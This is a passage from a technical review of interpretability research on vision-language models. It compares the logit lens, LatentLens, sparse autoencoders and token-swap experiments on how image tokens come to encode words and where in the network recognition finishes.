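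Blocking the final position from attending to the object and its adjacent tokens had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but lowered the score to 0.82 in layers 15 to 24 and to 0.89 in layers 21 to 31. This suggests that the model uses the object's tokens mainly in the middle and late layers, perhaps a little before the class words are most readable. The last two scores differ by only a few questions, so they are weak evidence about the exact order.

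When Neo and colleagues blocked this route in all layers at once, the score was still 0.67. Yet replacing the same tokens at the input had made 86.7% of the answers wrong. Much of the object's information must therefore reach the answer through other positions, perhaps the words of the question. They tested one alternative, that the model collects a summary in the last row of image tokens, but blocking attention to that row had no effect.

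In the study's simple account, image tokens start out unreadable, gradually turn into words and then supply those words to the answer. Later work supports part of this account. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the logit lens to the outputs of the most influential attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). Most of these heads transferred content related to the final answer. The paper concludes that the information at the image tokens is already partly converted to text when the heads retrieve it.

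The claim that image tokens are unreadable in early layers is less well supported. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with words in the context of whole sentences and found most tokens interpretable from the earliest layers on. Even under the logit lens, the depth at which object words appear varies between objects. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), "hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers, while "plate" appeared only in the middle ones. Layer 26 is therefore a poor estimate of where an inspection prompt would begin to work.

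### A count over 173,173 tokens

*Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) found a far lower hit rate in a much larger count. Cho and Kim ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 COCO pictures and applied the logit lens to all 173,173 image tokens at the final layer. They counted a token as a hit if its top $k$ vocabulary items included a word for any object labelled anywhere in the picture. They then repeated the count with the vocabulary restricted to 176 object words, which cover 62 COCO categories.

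| Items inspected ($k$) | Full vocabulary (151,665 items) | 176 object words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03% | 40.44% |
| 5 | 7.87% | 69.56% |
| 10 | 12.38% | 79.78% |
| 30 | 21.72% | 89.24% |

The 2.03% isn't directly comparable with the 23.7% in LLaVA. Cho and Kim included every background token, which may have no appropriate object word, and read only the last layer instead of the best one. But their definition of a hit was more lenient, since "dog" would count as correct for a token showing lawn if a dog appeared elsewhere in the picture.

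The restriction changes nothing in the image token. If $z_w$ is the score of word $w$ and $S$ is the set of permitted words, the new probability is

$$p(w \mid S) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{u \in S} e^{z_u}}$$

Restricting the vocabulary to object words removes their competitors but keeps the object words in the same order. Suppose a token's top items are a comma, "the", "brown" and a line break, with "dog" in 40th place and every other object word below it. This token counts as a miss with the full vocabulary even at $k = 30$, but as a hit with the restricted vocabulary at $k = 1$. The token favours "dog" over "cat" and "car", but the full-vocabulary count doesn't reflect this.

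However, the restriction also makes lucky hits more likely, and the figures come without a chance baseline. With 176 words for 62 categories, a picture with three labelled categories would have about nine correct words on average. If 30 of the 176 words were drawn at random, the chance of including at least one of the nine would be

$$1 - \frac{\binom{167}{30}}{\binom{176}{30}} \approx 82\%$$

The 89.24% at $k = 30$ is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The 40.44% at $k = 1$ is stronger, because a random first choice would succeed only about 5% of the time. But a fixed preference for common words such as "man" could score well without using the picture. Scoring each token against the labels of a different picture would measure how much of the 40% comes from such preferences.

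An inspection prompt that asks for an object works much like the restricted vocabulary. It may reveal a preference that the ordinary logit lens misses, but also produce more correct matches by chance.

Cho and Kim also used restricted readings to guide captions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each step, their method keeps only the next words that are already plausible under the model's prediction. It finds the image token whose reading over those words best matches the prediction, then multiplies the two distributions. The score for objects in the captions, which penalises both invented and missing objects, rose slightly, from 79.85 to 81.16. It fell to 1.52 when the method read image tokens over the full vocabulary, which shows that unrestricted readings are of little use in this model.

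### Why a low hit rate can come from the readout

The choice of the last layer is one reason for caution. No later layer attends to the image tokens' final states, and the model doesn't use its predictions at those positions. In the supplement to their paper, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki derive the consequence for ordinary training, where the loss covers only the answer text. For the final-layer state $h_L(s)$ of any image token $s$,

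$$\nabla_{h_L(s)} L_{\text{text}} = 0$$

Training therefore does not directly push these final states to resemble any word. Earlier states do receive a training signal, though it is often weak. An unreadable final state is therefore little evidence about what the same token contained ten layers earlier, when its contents could still affect the answer.

Large components that many tokens share can also hide an object's information. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, computed the directions along which the vectors of caption text vary most, then removed those directions from image tokens:

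$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v - m) \cdot k_i\big)\, k_i$$

Here $v$ is the image token's vector, $m$ is the average text vector and the $k_i$ are the main text directions. This could matter for the logit lens because a component shared by most tokens can hide the object word. For example, in the vector $(10, 2)$, let the first entry be shared by most tokens and the second encode a bench. If the output row for "the" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "bench" is $(0, 1)$, "the" scores 10 and "bench" scores 2. With the first entry removed, "the" scores 0 and "bench" still scores 2, so "bench" ranks first.

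Saini and colleagues tested the removal by training linear classifiers to detect 80 COCO categories from the image tokens. At every layer, the classifiers performed better after the removal. Subtracting directions cannot add information about the picture, so the original vectors must already have contained the information the classifiers used, but in a form that was harder to extract.

An exact-match count also excludes the word fragments and likely next words that the logit lens often returns. For all these reasons, a logit-lens hit rate should be treated as a low estimate of what the tokens encode, provided that chance hits are controlled for.

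### Words emerge without direct training

The logit lens works on image tokens even though LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, examined this in a LLaVA-style model they built on the language model Qwen2.5-3B. At the input, the embedding lens matched image tokens to unrelated strings such as "_DM" and "_status", and the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.1 for most patches. At the output, the logit lens returned words like "tail" and "belly" for a cat, and "guitar" and "helmets" for another picture. They conclude that the language model translates image tokens into text to some extent, and that this ability emerges from training on text positions alone.

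Kim and colleagues support the translation with a small set of examples, for which they picked two of the top three words by hand for each token. These examples show that relevant words can appear, but not how often. Kim and colleagues also used different lenses at the two ends of the model, so the change of lens may explain part of the contrast. The LLaVA replacement experiment shows that information about the object can be present at the input despite the poor match there.

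Object words may emerge at image positions because image and text tokens pass through the same layers. Those layers learned to turn text states into word predictions, and they may push image tokens in a similar direction even when training doesn't reward this. Neo and colleagues similarly suggest that transformers build predictions by promoting concepts from the vocabulary, and that this process carries over to image tokens.

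Kim and colleagues also tested whether the language model's processing of image tokens matters for its answers. They trained versions in which image tokens could not attend to one another in the language model, although text could still attend to them. The average score on two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image fell from 39.3 to 24.9 in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 45.0 to 40.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The processing clearly helps, particularly in the smaller model, but the experiment doesn't establish that it helps by turning image tokens into words.

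### Training image tokens to be readable

The second loss that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add at the image positions, which they call Logit Lens Loss, trains for readable words directly. For a picture with a labelled cat, the steps are:

1. Project the cat's bounding box onto the grid of image tokens. Call all the image tokens $P$ and those that overlap the box $P'$.
2. Apply the logit lens to the final-layer state of every image token, and take the probability $p_s$ of the word "cat" at each token $s$.
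3. Penalise low probabilities inside the box and high probabilities outside it.
4. Add the result, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual loss on the answer text.

The formula for the third step is

$$L_{\text{LLL}} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p_s \;+\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} -\log(1 - p_s)$$

If "cat" has a probability of 0.01 at every token, the first term is about 4.61 and the second about 0.01, so nearly all the initial loss comes from the tokens inside the box. Raising the probability there to 0.5 reduces the first term to 0.69. Averaging the two groups separately prevents the many tokens outside the box from outweighing a small object. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", the method applies the loss to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" and averages the results. A box usually contains some background too, so the loss also trains a few tokens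 of sofa or floor to return "cat".

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on the text loss alone and versions fine-tuned on both losses. Each cell below gives the figures in that order.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Object outlines from the logit lens, RefCOCO (overlap, %) | 59.4 / 61.2 / 67.8 | 63.2 / 65.1 / 71.2 |
| Yes/no questions about objects, POPE (accuracy, %) | 86.23 / 90.03 / 92.40 | 86.77 / 90.50 / 93.87 |
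| Pointing to an object's centre (median error, pixels) | 13.60 / 12.95 / 9.21 | 7.07 / 6.95 / 6.30 |
| General questions, VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 78.8 / 78.9 / 79.0 | 80.5 / 80.6 / 80.9 |

The better outlines are the least surprising result, because the loss trains the model to do almost exactly what that test measures. The pointing result is more informative because the model had to write coordinates as text for types of object absent from its fine-tuning data, and the error in LLaVA still fell by nearly a third. General question answering barely changed.

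The POPE gain may come from the extra labels as much as from making the tokens readable, because the added loss supplies the location of each object, which the yes/no questions in the text loss do not. The gain was smaller when the fine-tuning data came from a different task. After training on RefCOCO alone, Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.90% on POPE with both losses and 86.30% with the text loss only, compared with 86.77% for the original model.

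The loss worked best at the last layer. Applying it to layers 13 to 16 of Qwen2.5-VL instead reduced POPE accuracy from 93.87% to 91.37%, not far above the 90.50% from the text loss alone. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki think this is because the last layer closely matches the output matrix. Their maps were still unreliable in crowded scenes, such as when several people filled much of the picture.

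## LatentLens: image tokens can be described from the first layer on

In LLaVA, the logit lens, which compares every image token with the same output matrix, finds object words mostly in the later layers. Krojer and colleagues released LatentLens in February 2026, and it appeared at ICML 2026. It instead compares image tokens with the hidden states of words in ordinary sentences. In most of the models they tested, it finds fitting words for most image tokens, even at the input. LatentLens uses no patching or inspection prompt, but its results suggest which layer of a text prompt would best fit an early image token.

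### How LatentLens works

The embedding matrix has one vector for each vocabulary item, whatever sentence the item appears in. A hidden state is more specific. In "stone tower with gold clocks", the state at "clocks" has taken in information from the words before it, so it can encode that the clocks are gold and belong to a stone tower. LatentLens searches a large store of such states:

1. Collect short texts. Krojer and colleagues used 2.99 million phrases from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described regions of photographs.
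2. Run every phrase through the VLM's language model without an image. Save the hidden states at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary item per layer.
3. Run the VLM on a picture and take an image token's hidden state $h_i^{\ell'}$.
4. Compute its cosine similarity with every stored state $r_{j,t}^{\ell}$, the state of word $t$ in phrase $j$ after layer $\ell$.
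5. Return the words and phrases that belong to the five most similar states.

The search covers all eight stored layers at once, so an image token from layer 0 can match a text state from layer 16.

For an image token over the clock on a church tower, the nearest stored state might be the one at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". LatentLens then returns "clocks" as the label and the phrase as a fuller description. If the vocabulary splits a word into pieces, such as "b", "elf" and "ry" for "belfry", readers can use the phrase to rejoin them. On a church-tower patch like this one, LatentLens gave accurate matches at all layers, while the logit lens gave some fitting words only at a late layer.

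The phrase needs more caution than the label because LatentLens picks the closest phrase in its store rather than writing one for the picture. "Gold" may appear only because it was in the same stored phrase as "clocks". Krojer and colleagues checked 50 matches whose label already fitted. The words before the label improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%.

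At an image token over the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word.

The store takes about two hours of GPU time and 26 GB for each language model, but a random 1% of it works almost as well. In three of the models, the share of interpretable tokens was 67% with the small store and 72% with the full one.

### Results from 15 models

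For a controlled comparison, Krojer and colleagues paired three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the projector on detailed captions. DINOv2 is a useful contrast because it learned from images alone. They also tested six existing VLMs.

For each model, layer and method, GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five returned words fitted each of 100 sampled image patches. On average across models and layers, it rated 68% of image tokens as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

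The average hides large differences between models:

| Models | Interpretable with LatentLens (average over layers) |
|---|---|
| Nine controlled pairs | about 75% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 55–62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33–35% |

The figure for the controlled pairs can be calculated from the overall average and the other rows. The six existing models average about 58%, so the headline figure depends heavily on small models with frozen language models. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, most tokens were not interpretable, although LatentLens still did better than the other lenses. Size alone can't explain this, because Molmo-72B scored 78%. The Molmo models may have an advantage because the nine controlled pairs follow their training recipe.

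LatentLens improves on the logit lens most in the early layers, where the logit lens made fewer than 25% of tokens interpretable in every controlled pair. In the late layers of the OLMo pairs, the logit lens reached 60% to 80%, about as high as LatentLens. The tuned lens didn't close the early gap. With LLaMA3 and DINOv2, for example, it made 6.4% of tokens interpretable, compared with 7.2% for the logit lens and 77.4% for LatentLens.

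The type of training matters more than the design of the projector. In the OLMo and CLIP pair, replacing the projector with a single matrix changed the 72.3% score by only 0.2 points, and training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5 points. But the score fell by 34.2 points when the researchers trained the model to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. Image tokens therefore seem to become describable through training on descriptions, not just from connecting a vision encoder to a language model.

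### How much the 68% depends on the criteria

"Interpretable" is a looser standard than describable or nameable. GPT-5 judged a region of nine patches (the token's own and its eight neighbours), so a word can fit a neighbouring patch rather than the token's own. The region is only 1.6% of the picture in a 24 by 24 grid, and some tolerance is reasonable because the encoder mixes information from nearby patches.

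Giving credit for "abstract" and "global" matches makes a bigger difference. In a count pooled over ten models, 65% of interpretations named something visible in the region, 19% named a related idea (abstract), and 16% named something elsewhere in the picture (global). If tokens split the same way, removing the global matches would lower the 68% to about 57%, and counting only things visible in the region would lower it to about 44%. These estimates are rough because the percentages are shares of interpretations, not of tokens.

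All three lenses were judged by these criteria, so the criteria don't explain why LatentLens scored higher. The corpus might explain part of the difference. Visual Genome phrases describe visible things, so almost any word from them could fit some photograph. The other lenses can return anything in the vocabulary, including punctuation and fragments of computer code. Restricting the candidates can raise a hit rate sharply, as it did in Cho and Kim's count. A fairer comparison would limit all three lenses to words that occur in Visual Genome.

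Two other results roughly indicate how often LatentLens succeeds by luck. With the same corpus and judge, LatentLens made 11.7% of tokens interpretable after only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little. In the model trained to answer "top" or "bottom", the figure was 38.1%, and the matches were a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these matches may reflect real information about position, so the 38.1% may not be purely chance. But it is higher than the scores of the two weakest existing models, so those scores are hard to interpret.

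The judge itself is fairly reliable. Its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.844, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.51. The judge's agreement with the annotators was thus about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. However, the authors did the annotation, and each figure for one model and layer is based on 100 patches, so a score of 68% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

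*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) independently replicated LatentLens on four models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL, with the same kind of GPT-5 judge. The results support the method, but the paper's own readout, the verbalization lens, did as well or better on all four models. The paper also found that a small share of LatentLens matches, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, were whitespace tokens with high cosine similarity but no meaning.

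Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the VLM causally uses what LatentLens finds. They tried zeroing out interpretable and uninterpretable image tokens to compare the effects on captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report. The DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions than the CLIP and SigLIP models (an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8), but their image tokens were about as interpretable. A high LatentLens score therefore doesn't mean that the tokens contain everything the model needs to describe a picture well.

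### Early image tokens resemble mid-layer text states

LatentLens searches several layers at once, so it also shows which layer the best matches come from. Image tokens at the input mostly match text states from the middle layers rather than from layers near the input, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap.

With OLMo and SigLIP, most matches for input-layer image tokens come from layer 8. From layer 8 onwards, image tokens match text states from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16, whichever layer the image token is taken from. In all six existing models, input-layer image tokens also match text states from a later layer, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the gap is smaller, from the input to layer 4.

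Krojer and colleagues think the vision encoder and projector have already done work that a language model needs several layers to do for text. An image token enters the language model with information from the rest of the picture, whereas a word vector contains no information about its sentence until attention adds context. Image tokens also change little after they enter, which fits this explanation. In the controlled models, an image token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while a text token's often falls below 0.4 by layer 4.

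The exact layer of the best match is uncertain. The store has no states between layers 8 and 16, so a true best match at layer 11 would appear at layer 8 or 16. It also leaves out the word vectors at layer 0, though the embedding lens's low similarities suggest that these would rarely be the best match. In one model, the best matches consistently come from layer 16, which could be because the states of some layers have a high cosine similarity with almost any vector. Krojer and colleagues looked for a few dominant dimensions that could cause this and found no systematic evidence of them.

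### What this predicts for the target layer

The leap leads to a prediction about patching, which nobody appears to have tested on image tokens. A vector inserted at target layer $\ell^*$ goes next to layer $\ell^* + 1$, which learned to process the text states that layer $\ell^*$ produces. It should therefore work best when it resembles those states. If $m(\ell)$ is the text layer that best matches image tokens from source layer $\ell$, the prediction is

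$$\ell^* \approx m(\ell)$$

For OLMo with SigLIP, an image token from layer 0 should be inserted at about layer 8, and one from layer 16 at layer 16. For Qwen2-VL-7B, an image token from layer 0 should be inserted at about layer 4. The layer 0 cases differ from the usual advice for text, which is to insert the vector at the source layer or earlier.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, provide indirect support. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that image tokens skipped the language model's early layers. The original model averaged 52.7 across four groups of benchmarks. When image tokens entered at layers 4, 5 and 6, the averages were 53.2, 53.3 and 52.9, but when they entered at layer 10, the average fell to 51.3. So image tokens need little processing in the first few layers. But because these models were trained for late entry, the result doesn't show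 that an ordinary LLaVA token would work at layer 5 of a text prompt.

The prediction also depends on the vector's length. Long vectors change little from layer to layer, so an image token inserted at layer 0 at its original length should reach layer 8 almost intact, and the choice between target layers 0 and 8 should matter little. The choice should matter more for a vector shortened to the length of a word token's vector, because the early layers would alter it before it reached the layers it fits. Inserting at layer 0 at the original length is therefore a sensible first attempt, and it also limits placeholder contamination.

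Fan and colleagues tested shortening in the VLM's normal run by multiplying LLaVA's image tokens by 0.01. The early layers then changed the image tokens about as much as they change text, but the model's image understanding got worse. This fits the prediction, but the test was severe because it made the average image token less than half as long as a word vector.

### Sparse autoencoders find shared features mainly in deeper layers

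Several studies seem to contradict LatentLens, because they find that images and text share a representation mainly in deeper layers. Most rely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $h$ from a few active entries in a long list of features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Researchers then describe each feature by the inputs that activate it, such as texts about dogs.

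Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b language model and trained only a linear projector. Since the language model hadn't changed, they could use existing sparse autoencoders trained on its text states. At each layer they measured three things for image tokens:

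- how badly the autoencoder reconstructed them;
- how many features it needed;
- whether any of the three strongest features in a picture had a description that GPT-4o considered a strong match for the picture's content.

All three levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens fit the language model's features from that layer on but are misaligned in earlier layers.

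However, they compared image tokens at each layer only with text features from the same layer. If input-layer image tokens resemble text from the middle layers, as LatentLens suggests, an autoencoder trained on text features from early layers should reconstruct them badly, so the Mid-Layer Leap predicts the poor early fit.

Reconstruction error is also a squared distance, so it grows with the vector's length. If an autoencoder misses by 10% of the vector's length, the squared error is 0.01 for a vector of length 1 and 16 for a vector of length 40. Long image tokens could therefore look badly misaligned by reconstruction error but well aligned by cosine similarity, which ignores length. Differences in length are a harder way to explain the results on matching feature descriptions, so those results are better evidence that something changes around layer 18.

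In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Human raters looked at what activated a sample of features in each modality. Features responded to the same concept in images and text more often in deeper layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for most of the classes examined in LLaVA-1.5, the features most active on a class's images overlapped with those most active on its text, but it describes this result as preliminary and qualitative.

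Rajaram and colleagues also tested more than resemblance by adding a vector to all image tokens to make LLaVA-NeXT describe a different class of object. Vectors computed from pictures of the two classes worked, especially in early layers. For example, given a picture of hay bales and a vector for "pizza", the model described a picnic. Vectors computed from text, either from the output matrix or from the class names' hidden states, worked no better than a random vector.

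So text states can't simply replace image tokens, even when the two have high cosine similarity. But the text states in this test again came from the same layer as the image tokens. According to LatentLens, a text state from a middle layer would be a better substitute for an image token at an early layer. Testing that substitution would be a direct causal test of the Mid-Layer Leap.

The mismatch in the early layers may also depend on how the projector is trained. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, which pushes image tokens towards the language model's labelled text features.

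### How many image tokens carry information about the picture

Fan and colleagues tested whether each image token depends on the picture at all. They took LLaVA-1.5's image tokens at the language model's input, grouped them by cosine similarity, and compared the groups across 10,000 COCO pictures. About 60% of the tokens were "alive", meaning they carried information specific to the picture. The other 40% were nearly the same in every picture. Most of these were "dead" tokens, which receive little attention, and the rest were "sink" tokens, which have unusually large vectors or attract attention regardless of their content.

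Removing the dead tokens, about 30% of the total, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of alive tokens lowered it to 50.1. This is better evidence than similarity alone, because it measures how well the model performs without the dead tokens.

The large-vector tokens in this study are the register tokens that earlier research thought might encode features of the whole image. Fan and colleagues found that register tokens from different images had cosine similarities above 0.99, and that removing them did no harm. Using an inspection prompt on a register token in LLaVA is therefore unlikely to reveal much about a particular image.

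The 60% is close to the LatentLens score for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is between 55% and 62%, but the two figures measure different things. A token can depend on the picture without matching any words, and one that never changes can match "background" by luck. Krojer and colleagues noticed during their project that uninterpretable tokens often had the same nearest words and lay in unimportant background regions. These sound like Fan's dead tokens, so the two groups may overlap.

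The division into alive and dead tokens may not apply to newer VLMs. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. The low LatentLens score for Qwen2.5-VL-32B therefore probably has another cause.

They also argue that a single alive token can encode an object, its colour and a count. To test this, they made 70 pictures in which one small object or piece of text filled exactly one patch, and asked the model about each. The model recognised only six of the objects, but gave the right colour and count for five of those. This shows that one patch can supply several facts, but six objects are too few to show that it usually does.

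In this test, the model often named the background colour instead of the object's. When shown the digit 9 on a green background, it answered "green", even after the researchers had changed the digit to blue. If an inspection prompt returned "green" for that digit's token, the word could accurately describe a token that contains the wrong colour.

### Which results really disagree

The percentages in these studies come from very different comparisons:

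| Study | Image tokens compared with | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krojer and colleagues | Text states from eight layers | One of five words fits the nine-patch region, a related idea or another part of the picture | 68% of tokens, averaged over layers and models |
| Fan and colleagues | Word vectors at the input | The object's COCO label, for tokens inside its bounding box | About 2% at the input, about 10% after layer 7 |
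| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features from the same layer | One of a picture's three strongest features matches its content | Levels off around layer 18 of 26 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Features learned from images and text together | Raters describe a feature's image and text examples in the same way | Share of features rises with depth |

The gap between 2% and 68% comes mostly from differences in measurement. Fan and colleagues required the exact object label, while Krojer and colleagues accepted any related word. When Krojer and colleagues applied this looser criterion to the embedding lens, the readout Fan and colleagues used, typically 11% to 35% of tokens in existing models were interpretable. The looser criterion therefore explains part of the difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and comparing tokens with words in context explains much of the rest. For example, a token over a dog's flank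 can match "fur" in a sentence at the input even if the embedding matrix doesn't return "dog" for it.

The disagreement about depth is harder to settle. In the early layers, the LatentLens and sparse autoencoder results are compatible, because LatentLens searches text from all layers and the autoencoders use only the token's own layer. In the middle layers, the results should agree but don't quite. LatentLens finds that in some 32-layer models, image tokens match text from their own layer starting at about layer 8, a quarter of the way through. Venhoff and colleagues don't find a good fit until more than two thirds of the way through Gemma. This could be because their model is smaller, because it has a linear projector, or because fitting a whole set of text features is harder than matching one nearby text state.

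Applying the autoencoder from layer 8 or 12 of Gemma to image tokens from the input would help decide between the explanations. If it reconstructed them better than the early autoencoders do, after correcting for length, and its features described the picture, the late convergence would largely result from comparing the wrong layers. If it didn't, the high cosine similarities in LatentLens would reflect a looser resemblance, and a middle target layer would be less promising for an inspection prompt.

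## Swapping image tokens between photographs to find where recognition ends

A name decoded from an image token may not affect the model's answer, especially if it was decoded from a late layer. In a 32-layer model, an image token's state after layer 26 can affect the answer only if a later position attends to it in the last six layers.

Replacing image tokens tests whether the model's answer depends on them. Neo and colleagues replaced them with an average vector. Using tokens from a second photograph is more informative because the two photographs call for different specific answers, so the model's answer shows which photograph it relied on.

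### Two photographs, one answer

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, ran this test on photographs of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They kept only pictures whose subject the model could name without any intervention. Suppose one photograph shows Robin Williams and the other LeBron James:

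1. Run the model on the James photograph, ask it to identify the subject, and save the states of all image tokens at layer $\ell$.
2. Run it on the Williams photograph with the same prompt. At layer $\ell$, overwrite every image token with the saved state from the same position, and leave the text positions alone.
3. Let the model finish, and record whom it names.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

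For every image position $i$, the second step is

$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{Williams}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{James})$$

After the swap, the text positions keep any information about Williams they already hold, but the only image tokens they can attend to are James's. If the model still answers "Robin Williams", his identity must have reached the text positions before the swap, since nothing else from his photograph remains. If it answers "LeBron James", the layers after the swap still transfer enough information from the image tokens to determine the answer.

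In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer switched abruptly at about layer 20 of 32. Swaps before that layer usually produced the name from the inserted photograph, and later swaps usually produced the original name. Cohen and colleagues also tested two versions of LLaVA-MORE, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. The answer switched at layer 17 with a SigLIP encoder and, more gradually, at layer 24 with a CLIP encoder. The switch therefore seems to depend on the vision encoder as well as the language model's depth.

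Swaps between different kinds of subject gave almost the same curve. Up to layer 14, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the inserted subject every time, even when Spotify's logo replaced James. By then, the text positions had been able to attend to James's tokens for 13 layers. They may well have picked up some information about him, but the later information overrode it. The crossover is therefore an upper limit on the layer where recognition finishes. It doesn't show when recognition begins, or at which layer a name first becomes readable.

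Blocking attention gave similar results. Keeping the text positions from attending to the image tokens in the last third of LLaVA's layers hardly changed its answers, but doing so throughout the second half ruined them. Cohen and colleagues also blocked attention from the first layer up to a chosen one. In one example, LLaVA still named James when the block extended to layer 10. When it extended to layer 19, LLaVA described only a man in a yellow shirt holding a basketball, and at layer 20 it no longer mentioned the basketball either. The name briefly returned at layer 22.

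For ordinary objects in LLaVA-1.5, the logit lens finds the most object words at about layer 26, after this crossover. The two results come from different kinds of pictures, but they suggest a name can be easiest to read from the image tokens after the model stops needing it there.

*Getting to the Point* (2026) used the same kind of swap to study counting, including in a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also found a layer after which the image tokens no longer determined the answer, though that layer varied by model and training method.

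### The question's words take in the picture

The swap shows that the identity has left the image tokens by the crossover, but not which text positions hold it. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) examined the query tokens, which are the words of the user's request. They asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" and blocked attention along different routes. GPT-4 then compared the objects in each new description with those in the model's normal one, using the F1 score, which falls when objects are missing or invented. GPT-4 sometimes matched objects inconsistently, so even harmless changes gave a score of about 0.8.

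When Kaduri and colleagues stopped the generated words from attending to the image tokens at any layer, the score was 0.4 on 80 COCO pictures. The model still described the main objects, so it must have got them from the query tokens. It left out small details, such as a bagel next to a pigeon, and described an officer's white cap as black. When they instead stopped the query tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero.

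That zero is limited evidence. The model apologised and replied that it couldn't describe images, so the query tokens may have carried little more than the fact that a picture was present. The 0.4 is better evidence, because a model can't describe a pigeon from a request that contains no information about it.

Kaduri and colleagues tested identities more directly by keeping only the query tokens' states after the model had processed the request for a description, then asking new yes/no questions about the picture. The model answered 70.0% of questions about celebrities correctly, compared with 83.2% when it had the whole image. On questions about whether an object was present, it scored 56.7%, compared with 98.3% with the whole image. Guessing would score 50%. The query tokens therefore seem to store some identities even when the model is only asked for a description, but not a full inventory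 of the scene.

Most of the transfer happened in the middle layers. Access to the image in layers 20 to 40 alone, about a quarter of the network, gave scores between 0.75 and 0.81. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20, which ends at the crossover.

Recognition does not follow this route in every model or for every picture. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped the image tokens, the query tokens and the final token separately. In Qwen3-VL-4B, swapping the query tokens in the middle layers had nearly the full effect on recognition in natural photographs. In synthetic pictures, the same swap had no effect at any layer, and the answer depended on the image tokens throughout the network. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that patching only text tokens changed at most 2% of answers in nine VLMs. However, it patched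 only one chosen layer in each model, so the transfer may have happened in a later layer.

The image tokens are therefore only one useful source for an inspection prompt. The query's last token at layer 20 may play a role like that of the last token of a written name. Its decoded output would be harder to interpret, because that state also contains information from the question. If the question mentions a basketball player, for example, a decoded "LeBron James" may be partly a guess from the wording.

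### Freezing the image tokens

The language model may not need all 20 layers to work out who is in the picture. To test this, Cohen and colleagues chose a source layer $s$ and copied the image tokens' states from it into every later layer up to about layer 20:

$$h_i^{k} \leftarrow h_i^{s}, \qquad k = s+1, \ldots, 20$$

The text positions could still attend to the image tokens, but the states of those tokens were the same at every layer. If the subject's identity was already usable at layer $s$, the model should still name the subject.

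With the tokens frozen from layer 0, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still named almost 50% of the subjects it had originally recognised, and the CLIP version named over 30%. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 4 to 10 more layers of processing to do as well, and caught up when the freeze began at layer 13.

The successes are strong evidence that the image tokens already contained enough information to name those subjects when they entered the language model. The failures are harder to interpret, because later layers may be unable to read a subject's identity in the form it has at layer 0.

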